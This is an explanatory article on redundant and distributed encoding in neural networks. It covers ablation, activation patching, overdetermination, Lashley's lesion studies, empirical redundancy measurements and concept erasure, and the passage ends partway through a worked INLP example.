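# Redundant distributed encoding in neural networks and what it means for locating computation

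## What do "distributed", "redundant" and "necessary" mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing lists of numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms the list. A network is redundant when more than one part can provide the same information or perform the same function. It can then keep working after losing any one of those parts, much as an aircraft with two engines can keep flying on one.

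Engineers generally welcome redundancy, but it causes trouble for mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour through the roles of its internal parts. The field relies heavily on removing a part and seeing what changes. If either of two parts could do a job, removing one changes nothing, and an experimenter who tests parts one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

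### Reading and changing a network's internal state

An activation vector is a list of numbers, the activations of a network's neurons at one layer and position while it processes an input. A direction is a unit vector in the same space. Taking the dot product of a direction u with an activation vector h reads the feature along u, and adding a multiple of u to h writes it. If u = (0.6, 0.8) stands for "this text is French" and h = (3, 4), the reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A direction may or may not line up with a single neuron, and there are infinitely many directions. Researchers therefore look for useful ones with tools such as a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to reconstruct activation vectors as sums of a few learned features.

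Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running activation vector, the residual stream, for each token position. At every layer, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) add their outputs to this stream. Attention heads carry information between positions. Given "The Colosseum is in", for example, a head might copy information about the Colosseum to the last word. An MLP works on each position separately, and might turn a representation of the Colosseum into one of Rome. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this picture of the residual stream as a shared channel. Because the stream is a sum, it doesn't show how much each component contributed, which hints at why redundancy arises easily in transformers.

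A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from activation vectors, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it or even has a feature for that property. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) describes a network with one neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe for "red" works perfectly by adding up the activations of the neurons for red square, red circle and so on, although the network has no single feature for red.

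Ablation removes a part's contribution. If the part is an attention head processing the prompt "The Colosseum is in", zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over many prompts, and resample ablation replaces it with the head's output on one other prompt, such as "The Louvre is in". If the part is a direction in activation space, zero ablation subtracts the activation's component along it, changing the activation h to h′ = h − (u·h)u, where u is the unit vector in that direction.

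The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. If a head's output is always close to a large constant, it gives later layers no information about the prompt, yet zeroing it may severely damage the model's performance because those layers have adapted to the constant. Mean ablation would do no harm here. However, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that both zero and mean ablation push a model too far from states it could actually reach, which is a reason to prefer values from a run on another input.

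Activation patching generalises this last option by replacing an activation in one run of the model with its value from a run on a different input. The second input determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying activations from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark, whereas copying them from "Il Colosseo è dentro" traces the language and may leave the machinery for recalling facts untouched. Activations can be copied in either direction. Noising puts values from the altered ("corrupted") prompt into a run on the original ("clean") one to see what breaks the right answer. Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run to see what restores the right answer.

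### Distributed, superposed, redundant

Writers on neural networks have long used "distributed" for several things at once. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, which follows a 1991 analysis by van Gelder, separates a representation that extends over many units from one in which different items share the same units. In current terms, a distributed code spreads one feature over many units. Superposition stores more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Redundancy makes one feature available from several parts of the network. A network can have any of these without the others, but discussions of robustness often assume that spreading a feature guarantees spare copies. LibreTexts says that extended representations resist damage because losing one of many units does not lose the concept, but this is true only if the remaining units are enough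 to represent it.

A code can be distributed without being redundant. Olah discusses an example, borrowed from Thorpe, in which four on/off neurons represent sixteen coloured shapes. Every object is a pattern over all four neurons and every neuron is on for eight objects, so the code is about as distributed as a code can be. Removing the third neuron makes the patterns 1011 and 1001 indistinguishable, along with every other pair that differs only in that place. The sixteen objects collapse into eight pairs, and the network can no longer identify any object with certainty. Removing any other neuron has the same effect, so each one is necessary.

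Adding a fifth neuron that is on whenever an odd number of the other four are on makes the information redundant. Any four of the five then determine the missing one, so the code survives the loss of any single neuron, though not of two. But a later layer that reads only the original four can't use the fifth to make up for a lost neuron. Information can therefore be redundant for an outside observer even when the function that depends on it is not.

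Superposition doesn't protect features against the loss of a dimension either. For example, two dimensions can hold three features along the directions (1, 0), (−½, 0.87) and (−½, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When the first feature is active at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, so a threshold at zero identifies the active feature, provided that only one is active at a time. Deleting the second dimension turns the second and third features both into −½, so they can't be told apart, while deleting the first dimension erases the first feature.

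Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) give a less clear-cut case in *Distributed Representations*, the chapter that gave the idea its standard form. They imagined units that respond to wide, heavily overlapping circular zones of a space, and asked how precisely the active units locate a point. The set of active units changes whenever the point crosses the edge of a zone, so precision is proportional to n·r^(k−1), where n is the number of units, r the radius of the zones and k the number of dimensions of the space. In six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies precision by 2⁵, or 32. The formula also implies that losing one unit in a hundred reduces precision by about one per cent. The loss is small because each unit contributes little, not because a spare copy replaces the lost unit.

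Ablating a single unit can hardly distinguish many small contributions from true redundancy, since it has almost no effect in either case. Ablating progressively more units can distinguish them, because performance declines steadily if the units make small contributions that add up, but stays flat until the last copy is removed if they are interchangeable.

### Two causes, either of which would do

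A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour while the rest of the network stays in place. It is sufficient if setting that part alone to the right value produces or restores the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda associate noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency, and stress that neither property implies the other. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score other models' answers in training, still labels its patching modes this way.

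Researchers usually measure the effect of an intervention with what causal analysts call the indirect effect. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write it as

IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

where x is the input, V the part under study, v its natural value, v′ the value that the experimenter forces on it, and m some measure of the output. If the model's score for "Rome" exceeds its score for "Paris" by 4 in the normal run and by 1 after the intervention, the indirect effect is 3. The underlying notion is older than neural networks. In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred.

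Two parents, each unaware of the other, ring the school to report that their child is ill, and the school marks the child as excused. Either call would have been enough, so by the test of dependence neither made a difference, although together they are the whole reason for the entry in the register. Philosophers call this overdetermination. According to Hitchcock (2007), many authors, though not Lewis himself, regard such cases as counterexamples to the claim that a cause must make a difference of this kind, and none of the many attempts to solve the problem is entirely satisfactory.

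The same puzzle arises in a network when a component C is active if either A or B is active. Heimersheim and Nanda contrast this OR arrangement with an AND arrangement, in which C is active only if both A and B are. In the table, the behaviour is present in the clean run and absent from the corrupted one.

| Intervention | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt A alone, or B alone, in the clean run | behaviour breaks | no change |
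| Corrupt A and B together in the clean run | behaviour breaks | behaviour breaks |
| Restore A alone, or B alone, in the corrupted run | no change | behaviour returns |
| Restore A and B together in the corrupted run | behaviour returns | behaviour returns |

In the OR case, ablating either part alone has an effect of zero, and ablating both has an effect of one. The interaction effect is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, so here it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. In the AND case it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, because ablating either part alone already does all the damage. Searching for redundancy with joint ablations takes a lot of compute. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and the single-ablation results don't show which of them to try.

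Denoising finds A and B at the first attempt. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, recommends it for this purpose because it finds activations that are sufficient even where redundancy makes them unnecessary. But denoising misses the inputs to an AND, and real networks contain both arrangements. A component that is sufficient in this sense may also depend on earlier components. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer that responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the answer, because its clean value already reflects what the head copied, but restoring the head alone does not. A circuit is the set of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour, and someone who used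 only denoising would identify a circuit of one neuron here.

If the father rings only when he learns that the mother has not, the register still comes out the same whether or not she rings, but now only one parent does. This is preemption, a term Mueller and colleagues use for networks in which later components matter only after an earlier one is removed. Such a backup component has little effect in the intact model but a large effect once another component is gone. Self-repair is the observation that later components partly compensate for an ablation in this way. Recording the intact model's activations will reveal two heads that both perform a task all the time, but may not reveal a head that would start performing it only after damage.

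### Where redundancy can lie

People often call a network redundant without specifying what is duplicated. Several directions within a single activation vector can encode the same property. If two neurons both encode whether the subject is plural, a probe can read this from either one, and can still read it after one is ablated. Linear erasure edits activation vectors until no linear probe can read a property better than chance, and it addresses only this kind of redundancy.

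Components can also duplicate each other, as when two heads both copy the name "Mary" to the end of a sentence. If both write it along the same direction, as they may, removing either head changes little, but removing that direction from the residual stream removes what both heads wrote. Conversely, a single head can write the name along two directions. Redundancy among heads therefore doesn't establish whether directions are redundant, or vice versa.

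Information may also be available at several layers and token positions. The residual stream carries forward what earlier layers wrote, and attention heads copy it from one position to another. Once a head has copied the identity of the Colosseum to the final word, overwriting it at the word "Colosseum" in a later layer comes too late to change the output. An experimenter could wrongly conclude that the position was never important.

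Finally, redundancy can occur in the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how each layer transforms what it receives. Unlike activation vectors, weights don't change from one input to the next. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 1, and it has two connections of strength 2 from units that always carry a signal of 1. Deleting either connection doesn't stop the neuron from firing, because the other still supplies an input of 2.

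What counts as necessary also depends on the size of the piece removed. Mueller and colleagues point out that a full layer is a causal bottleneck. Everything passes through it, so replacing its entire state with the state from another input has exactly the same effect as switching to that input. At that scale there is no redundancy and no information about location, and both appear only as the pieces get smaller.

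### Lashley's rats and the first distributed networks

The difficulty predates computers. Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, trained rats in mazes, destroyed parts of their cortex and tested what they remembered. *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?* describes one of his experiments, on 19 rats with injuries to between 14 and 50 per cent of the cortex. Lashley (1930), in *Basic Neural Mechanisms in Behavior*, concluded from such work that small lesions had no effect or a temporary one. After larger lesions, memory loss was proportional to the extent of the injury and, within wide limits, independent of its location. Lashley called the dependence of performance on the amount of remaining tissue "mass action". He also used the term "equipotentiality", which W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* quotes as the apparent capacity of any intact part to carry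 out functions lost when another part is destroyed.

Lashley did not claim this for every function. Rats lost a habit of telling light from dark only after injury to the area striata, the visual part of the cortex. Damage there also impaired the maze habit, but damage of the same size elsewhere impaired it equally. The maze habit suffered even in rats that had been blind throughout their training, so loss of sight could not explain this. The effect also depended on the difficulty of the task. Lesions of more than 15 per cent seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, whereas a simpler one survived lesions of as much as 50 per cent.

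These results rule out a single small store for the maze habit but leave open what there is instead. Lashley thought the graded amnesia could mean either that cells specialised for a habit are scattered evenly through the cortex or that no cells are specialised for it. Another possibility is that running a maze draws on many separate abilities, each with its own place in the cortex, and a larger lesion damages more of them. Whichever explanation is right, a loss in proportion to the damage indicates many small contributions. Only the simple maze habit, which survived the loss of half the cortex, looks like redundancy in the strict sense. Equipotentiality is also a risky analogy for neural networks because an injured rat can relearn. A network under ablation gets no further training, so whatever compensates for the missing part must already be in its weights.

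Hinton and colleagues damaged a network whose every connection they could inspect. It linked 20 three-letter words to randomly chosen meanings, using 30 units for letters, 30 for features of meaning and 20 in between. Each of these middle units helped represent many words. After long training, the network gave the right meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Removing any one middle unit typically raised the error rate a little for several words without wiping out any single word. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network made 140 errors. In 83 of these it produced exactly the meaning of another word, because connections among the meaning units pulled an imperfect pattern towards the nearest familiar one. Some of the network's resistance to damage therefore probably came from this correction among the meaning units rather than from spare copies in the middle layer.

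A further experiment added noise to every connection of the middle units, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. Retraining on most of the words also improved the few left out, even though the pairings of word and meaning were random. This is good evidence that all the words shared the same weights, but not that any word was stored twice. The authors expected a brain or network to have separate modules for different kinds of content, with distributed codes inside each, and called their representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

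Networks of this type can contain units with fairly local functions, although later researchers sometimes assumed that they were distributed throughout. According to LibreTexts, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone tested this assumption in 2005. They trained a network on a logic problem, worked out how local the function of each of its 16 hidden units was, and then removed the units one at a time. Removing a more local unit caused a more severe and specific deficit. Training had produced some units that mattered a great deal individually and others that did not, and telling them apart required examining the trained network.

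## How redundant are trained networks?

Large parts of a trained network are often unnecessary for any one task. Estimates of how much is spare vary widely, depending on which parts experimenters remove and how they measure the damage. But some behaviours collapse when a small set of parts is removed, and nothing else in the network takes over.

### Random samples of a layer

Some of the broadest measurements come from image classifiers. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023), Vedant Nanda, Speicher and colleagues examined 30 networks pre-trained on large collections of labelled photographs. (Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching, is a different researcher.) They trained linear probes for new tasks on randomly chosen neurons from the last layer before the output, then compared them with probes trained on the whole layer. In ResNet50, which has 2,048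 neurons in that layer, probes trained on a random fifth of the neurons came within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Different random samples gave almost the same accuracy, so the useful information wasn't confined to a few neurons, a pattern the researchers called diffused redundancy.

They measured it as

DR = 1 − f/n

where n is the number of neurons in the layer and f is the smallest number for which random samples reach, on average, a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy. The table uses a share of 90 per cent. The authors tried only a few sample sizes, with five random samples of each, so the values are coarse. The numbers of neurons kept follow from the formula.

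| Network | Neurons in layer | DR on CIFAR-10 (neurons kept) | DR on Flowers (neurons kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 0.70 (115) | 0.50 (192) |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 0.80 (102) | 0.50 (256) |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.90 (205) | 0.20 (1,638) |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 0.95 (102) | 0.50 (1,024) |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 0.95 (205) | 0.80 (819) |

Classifying CIFAR-10 takes about 100 to 200 neurons in each of these networks, although the widest layer is more than ten times as wide as the narrowest. The high redundancy percentages for wide layers therefore partly reflect an easy task. Telling apart the 102 kinds of flower takes many more neurons, and ResNet50 can spare only a fifth of its layer on that task, so a figure such as "90 per cent of this layer is redundant" means little unless the task is specified.

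Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activation vectors varies most, helps explain why random samples work. Samples of more than about 20 per cent of the neurons did nearly as well as the same number of top principal components. This suggests that the layer's activity varies mainly along relatively few directions, each involving most of the neurons, so almost any large sample captures them.

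These results don't establish that most of a layer can be deleted safely, for two reasons. As Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, a few classes accounted for most of the drop in accuracy, which the average hides. They also trained a new probe for each sample of neurons, whereas a network's own next layer has fixed weights and can't adapt to missing neurons.

### Prunable units and redundant units

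Two years earlier, Casper, Boix and colleagues had studied how removing units affects a network's own output in *Frivolous Units* (2021). They called a unit frivolous if a narrower network could compute the same function without it, and distinguished two types. A prunable unit can be removed with almost no change to the output. A redundant unit, in their narrow sense, is one whose activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer.

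Neither property implies the other. A unit whose outgoing weights are all zero is prunable even if no other unit resembles it. Conversely, suppose two units always have the same activity u, and the next layer needs to receive exactly u. Outgoing weights of 50.5 and −49.5 achieve this because they add up to 1, but removing the second unit would send 50.5u to the next layer. Ablation would therefore make both units look vital, while a probe would show that one of them adds no information.

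The researchers trained several image networks at widths from a quarter to four times the standard. To measure prunability, they removed units at random until the network's labels changed for 20 per cent of test images. To measure redundancy, they counted how many principal components explained 95 per cent of a layer's variance and treated the surplus units as redundant. In networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, doubling the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86 and the number of redundant units by 1.79 to 2.20. Across all the experiments, both types of frivolous unit more than doubled, with two exceptions, so they made up a growing share of wider networks. The number of units that were not frivolous also grew, but more slowly.

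The type of extra unit a network developed depended partly on its initial random weights. In AlexNet, an older image network, low-variance initial weights led to more prunable units, and high-variance ones led to more redundant units. In both cases, accuracy held up as width increased. An ablation study would have found many removable units in the low-variance network and far fewer in the high-variance one, although both had more units than they needed.

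### A direction that matters more than its neurons

Recent work on language models has compared removing a neuron with removing a direction that many neurons share. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, Oskin (2026) trained a non-standard 125-million-parameter model in which a quarter of each MLP's capacity went to units that compute "A and B" or "A and not B" from two learned features. This design makes some of the units easy to interpret. One unit in the first layer separates frequent tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words such as "Nintendo".

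Ablating this unit's output changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats. A nat is a unit of prediction error, and a rise of 0.001 nats increases perplexity, a standard measure of a language model's uncertainty, by about 0.1 per cent. Oskin then removed the direction that separates the two kinds of token from the layer's whole output, which removes every unit's contribution to that direction. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal norm. For a unit that tracks sentence boundaries, removing the corresponding direction did 228 times as much damage as removing a random one.

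Oskin concluded that many units carry each feature, so no single unit is necessary, and that researchers studying such a network should ablate directions rather than single units. The advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't establish that one unit can replace another, because hundreds of units each making a small contribution would produce the same result. Multiples of a random direction's effect are also hard to interpret, since ablating a random direction in a space of 768 dimensions may do very little.

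In the same model, removing the logical units from the first layer raised the loss by 2.23 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about nine, so no other layer could replace them. Removing them from any one deeper layer raised the loss only slightly. Removing them from all twelve layers raised it by 5.16 nats, whereas the separate increases add up to about 3.5. The interaction effect is therefore about 1.7 nats, and an OR arrangement would also produce a positive effect. However, removing an equal number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so much of the damage may come from removing so many units at once.

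### Joint ablations with the opposite sign

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, reports an interaction in the other direction. The model, Geneformer, is a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million individual cells. Kendiukhov used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to biological processes such as cell division. He chose eight groups of three related features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, and ablated them singly, in pairs and all together in 200 cells. He then measured the change in features at layer 17 and calculated

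R = |d(ABC)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is the standardised size of the change that each ablation causes. R equals 1 if the effects simply add up. It averaged 0.59 for triplets, and the equivalent ratio for pairs was 0.74. Of 5,000 measured effects on individual features at layer 17, 94.1 per cent were smaller than the sum of the separate effects and only seven were larger.

Kendiukhov calls this massive redundancy, but Oskin uses "redundancy" for a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate effects. Interchangeable parts would produce Oskin's pattern, so the two can't both be describing interchangeable parts. A ratio below 1 means that the separate ablations do overlapping damage. A chain can produce this. If A feeds B and B feeds C, removing any one of them stops the signal, so each separate effect is 1, the joint effect is 1, and R is one third. Features taken from successive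 layers of the same biological pathway could easily form such a chain.

Kendiukhov also says that redundancy deepens with the number of features, but a falling ratio is hard to avoid once effects overlap. If each feature alone had an effect of 1, the reported ratios would put the joint effect at 1.48 for two features and 1.77 for three, so the third feature would still add to the effect, but less than the second. Wholesale backup also seems less likely given another result in the same paper. When Kendiukhov ablated 4,065 features at layer 5 one at a time, all but eight had at least one significant effect on a later layer. However, these effects were on internal features in just 20 cells and may not have reached the model's output.

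### Spread over many heads, or concentrated in one

Models that perform the same task can differ in how evenly they spread a function across their components. To say what colour a strawberry usually is when shown a picture of a blue one, a vision-language model has to disregard the colour in the picture. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) used activation patching to find the attention heads that promote the answer "red". They studied five models and kept only the pictures for which a model correctly answered questions about both the image and the usual colour. Ablating all the promoting heads switched between 68 and 96 per cent of the answers about the usual colour to the colour in the picture. It changed at most 7.5 per cent of the answers about the picture itself.

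Results for single heads varied more. Qwen-VL 7B has 21 promoting heads, and the most important one switched only 9.4 per cent of answers by itself. Of the answers that the whole group switched, 85.5 per cent still switched whichever single head was removed. PaliGemma 3B has eight promoting heads, and one of them switched 58.7 per cent of answers alone, about 60 per cent of the group's effect. The authors attribute the difference to architecture. Size may matter too, since the top head's effect was smaller in the larger model of each family. It fell from 58.7 to 18.1 per cent between PaliGemma 3B and 10B, and from 41.1 to 9.4 per cent between Qwen-VL 3B and 7B.

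Measuring only whether the answer changes exaggerates the redundancy here. The answer switches from "red" to "blue" only when "blue" scores higher. If "red" leads by 3 points and five heads each contribute 1 point to that lead, removing any one leaves the answer unchanged, but removing all five reverses it. Lietzow and colleagues found something close to this. Ablating one head reduced the correct colour's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points even when the answer stayed the same, so these heads behave more like separate contributors to the lead than like spare copies of one another.

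*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) examines redundancy across layers and token positions. Its model, Laya, reads a text and picks one of several options, each with a name and a description. The network processes the text and options together and scores each option at a marker token placed before it. When the authors moved each name to another option's description, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name in 66.9 per cent of 320 questions. Blocking attention from each marker to its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16.2 per cent.

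Blocking all four layers lowered the figure by 50.7 points, more than blocking any single layer did, so the authors say that the model reads the name redundantly across several layers. But blocking layer 16 alone lowered it by 41.2 points, about four fifths as much. The layers contribute unequally, and the others can't make up for the loss of layer 16. By contrast, the largest effect of any single head was 8.8 points, and the ten most important heads accounted for only 29 per cent of the summed effect of all the heads that favoured the name.

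The same model shows a clearer case of redundancy when each name is next to its proper description. Its accuracy was then 90.3 per cent. Accuracy was 90.6 per cent with attention from the markers to the names blocked in all 28 layers, and 88.4 per cent with attention to the descriptions blocked instead. It barely changed because each source can support the right answer without the other, so neither result shows that the model hardly uses the blocked source. Only putting the names and descriptions in conflict revealed which the model usually follows. This redundancy comes from the input, which states the same thing twice, rather than from duplicated mechanisms in the model.

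### Behaviours that don't survive

Other experiments have found sets of components that the rest of the network cannot replace. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 70B on sequences that follow the pattern ABA or ABB. After "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", for example, "map cup" calls for "map". The words were random, so the model couldn't rely on familiar associations, but it still answered correctly 95 per cent of the time.

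They identified three sets of attention heads. Heads in early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern, heads in middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word that has that role. They scored every head by activation patching and then ablated heads cumulatively, starting with the highest scores. For each of the three sets, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they ablated the lowest-scoring head in the same layer in place of each high-scoring one, and the model kept working until they had ablated almost all of its heads.

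This is strong evidence against hidden backup heads. A backup head would score low in the intact model, so the procedure would leave it in place until late. If any existed, they didn't preserve performance on the task. The control makes it unlikely that the model failed merely because it had lost a certain number of heads, although removing the lowest-scoring heads gives a sharper contrast than removing random ones would. But Yang and colleagues ablated heads in growing groups, so two of the retrieval heads, for example, might still be able to compensate for each other's loss.

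Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, searched directly for a backup. A person is a likely continuation of "The victim was examined by the", whereas a thing is a likely continuation of "The victim was blinded by the". The researchers measured a model's average score for several hundred nouns for people, minus its average for nouns for things. They then looked for circuits in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They ranked edges, which are connections from one component to another, using a fast approximation to activation patching.

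Recovering 85 per cent of the difference between the two kinds of sentence took 1.74 per cent of the edges in Qwen and between 7 and 13 per cent in the other models. Far fewer edges were necessary, since ablating the top 20 reduced the recovered share to below 10 per cent in all four models, while ablating other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. In separate tests, the authors repeated the search after deleting these 20 edges and after deleting the entire circuit. Neither search found a strong replacement.

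This counts against a compact second circuit that works independently of the first. It leaves several other kinds of redundancy open:

- A backup made of thousands of weak connections could escape a search for a strong circuit.
- The search scores edges individually, so it could miss two remaining edges that back each other up.
- One of the highest-scoring edges carries the input to the first MLP. A backup in a later layer might depend on the same early signal, and would fail along with the main circuit once that edge had gone.
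- An edge carries a whole activation vector. Cutting it removes every copy of the information in that vector, so the test can't detect redundancy among directions.

The result is also limited to one sentence pattern and to examples on which the models already drew the distinction correctly. Punzo and colleagues caution that their circuits are neither complete nor unique, and that another measure or intervention method might identify different ones.

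### Why training might produce spare parts

Width is the explanation with the most direct support. Nanda and colleagues retrained ResNet50 with progressively narrower final layers, from 1,024 neurons down to 8, and the redundancy gradually disappeared. With eight neurons, a probe needed more than 90 per cent of them to match the full layer, which in practice means all eight. The experiments on frivolous units also support this explanation, since wider networks had more of those units. This held even in networks that had memorised random labels, so having many spare units doesn't show that a network has learned anything general.

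Dropout has had little effect on redundancy in experiments on image networks, even though it switches off random neurons at each training step and so penalises a network for depending on any one of them. When Nanda and colleagues varied its strength from 0.1 to 0.8, diffused redundancy barely changed. A penalty on correlations between neurons, which they had also expected to spread information around, made almost no difference either. Casper and colleagues found only modest effects from dropout and from weight decay, which keeps weights small. Other aspects of training had more influence. ResNet50 became considerably more redundant when its training images included small alterations designed to fool it, and vision transformers became more redundant after training on a larger set of photographs. Language models may behave differently, since all these tests used image networks.

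A third explanation is based on superposition, in which each active feature interferes with the readings of the others. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d. If s other features are active at strength 1, the interference with any one reading is about √(s/d). With 768 dimensions and 20 other active features, the interference is about 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. Perhaps a network could reduce this interference by writing a feature along two directions and averaging the readings.

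If only one feature gets a second direction, averaging the readings from its two directions halves the variance of the interference it receives. But the feature now disturbs all the others along two directions instead of one. If every feature gets a second direction, twice as many directions are active at any time, which exactly cancels the gain and returns typical interference to √(s/d). Extra directions within one activation vector would still protect against the loss of a direction, but a network in ordinary use doesn't lose any.

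Limited capacity also makes copying less likely for a simpler reason. A space of d dimensions can hold d features without interference, but only d/2 if each feature takes up two directions. When capacity is scarce, a network will usually gain more from storing a new feature than from storing an old one twice. Copies should therefore occur mainly in wide layers and for very important features. The experiments on width support the first prediction. None of the studies described here tested the second, or varied the amount of interference while holding width constant.

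A network can reduce interference without copies if a later layer discards weak readings and keeps strong ones. In the example above, a threshold of 0.5 would remove typical interference of 0.16 and let the signal of 1 through. This is a form of error correction, and it is feature-specific if it acts on readings along the feature directions rather than damping small disturbances in all directions equally.

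To test for it, a researcher can add a small disturbance to an activation vector and measure how much the output changes. Suppose that the feature directions are orthogonal, that εᵢ is the part of the disturbance along feature i, and that the change in the output is

D = C(|ε₁|ᵖ + |ε₂|ᵖ + …)

where C is a constant. The exponent p measures how steeply the damage grows with the disturbance along a feature, since doubling the disturbance multiplies the damage by 2ᵖ. If p is 2, then by Pythagoras' theorem D depends only on the total length of the disturbance, and it makes no difference whether one feature receives all of it or many features share it. If p is above 2, sharing it helps. Spreading a disturbance of fixed length evenly over n features multiplies the damage by n^(1−p/2), so with p = 4 and four features the damage falls to a quarter.

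An exponent of 2 would be expected without any special mechanism, because in a smooth network, standard measures of the difference between two sets of output probabilities grow with the square of a small enough disturbance. A value above 2 would mean that small errors change the output unusually little. If mixtures of features also did less damage than single features, as the formula predicts, this would show that the network responds differently to feature directions than to arbitrary ones. That would give another reason why a small intervention can leave the output unchanged even when the network uses the feature, but it would not show that any feature has a second copy.

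## How many directions must be removed before a concept can no longer be read?

The number depends on how the experimenter chooses the directions. In one set of word vectors, a widely used procedure had to remove 14 directions before a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender fell to chance, while another procedure had to remove only one. Neither number is a count of copies of the information, because removing one direction can erase a property even when many neurons carry it.

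The methods below, which researchers call concept erasure, all edit activation vectors at one place in a network. A concept here is any property with labelled examples, such as gender or language.

### Remove what the classifier reads, then repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP. For a property with two values it works like this:

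1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activation vectors.
2. Remove the direction w that the classifier reads, replacing each vector h with h − (w·h)w. The classifier now gives every input the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors.
4. Repeat until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the commonest class.

The nullspace of a classifier is the set of vectors on which its reading is zero, and step 2 moves every activation vector into it. With more than two classes, a classifier uses several directions, and each round removes them all. Step 3 matters because step 2 guarantees that the old classifier fails, no matter how much information about the concept is left.

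Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to GloVe word vectors, which are not network activations but can be treated with the same algebra. They used 7,500 words each from three groups: those most strongly associated with men, those most strongly associated with women, and neutral words. A linear classifier distinguished the male words from the female words with 100 per cent accuracy at the start, 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP and 49.3 per cent after 35. Removing ten hand-picked directions instead, such as the difference between "he" and "she", left accuracy at 80.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

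A small example shows why this doesn't imply that the vectors contain dozens of copies of gender, any of which a classifier could use after the others were removed.

### Two copies along one direction

Suppose a label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two neurons each carry a noisy copy of it:

h₁ = y + noise of variance 1

h₂ = y + noise of variance 4

The noise is Gaussian and independent in the two neurons. A probe that reads only h₁ is right 84.1 per cent of the time, and one that reads only h₂ is right 69.1 per cent. The best classifier weights each neuron in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so it reads along the direction (4, 1). The quantity 4h₁ + h₂ averages +5 or −5 depending on the label, with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.47, so its sign gives the right label 86.8 per cent of the time.

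INLP removes the direction (4, 1), but the edited vectors still vary along the perpendicular direction (1, −4). The projection onto that direction is proportional to h₁ − 4h₂, which equals −3y plus noise of variance 1 + 16 × 4 = 65, so a refitted probe can still get 64.5 per cent of labels right. Removing (1, 1) instead leaves only the difference h₁ − h₂, in which the two copies of y cancel, so a refitted probe gets 50 per cent.

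The difference is larger when there is less noise. If both variances are a hundred times smaller, the best classifier still uses the direction (4, 1), and removing that direction still leaves −3y plus noise. But the noise is now so small that a refitted probe is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent, as before, if (1, 1) is removed instead.

Changing y from −1 to +1 moves the average activation vector from (−1, −1) to (1, 1), a shift along the direction (1, 1). A good classifier gives more weight to the more reliable neuron, so it uses a different direction. That direction works well for reading the label, but removing it does not fully erase the label.

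INLP takes two rounds here, which happens to match the number of copies. The match is a coincidence. If ten neurons carry ten copies with independent noise of equal variance, the best classifier weights them all equally, its direction coincides with the one along which the label acts, and a single round erases everything. Conversely, suppose only one neuron carries the label:

h₁ = y + c

h₂ = c

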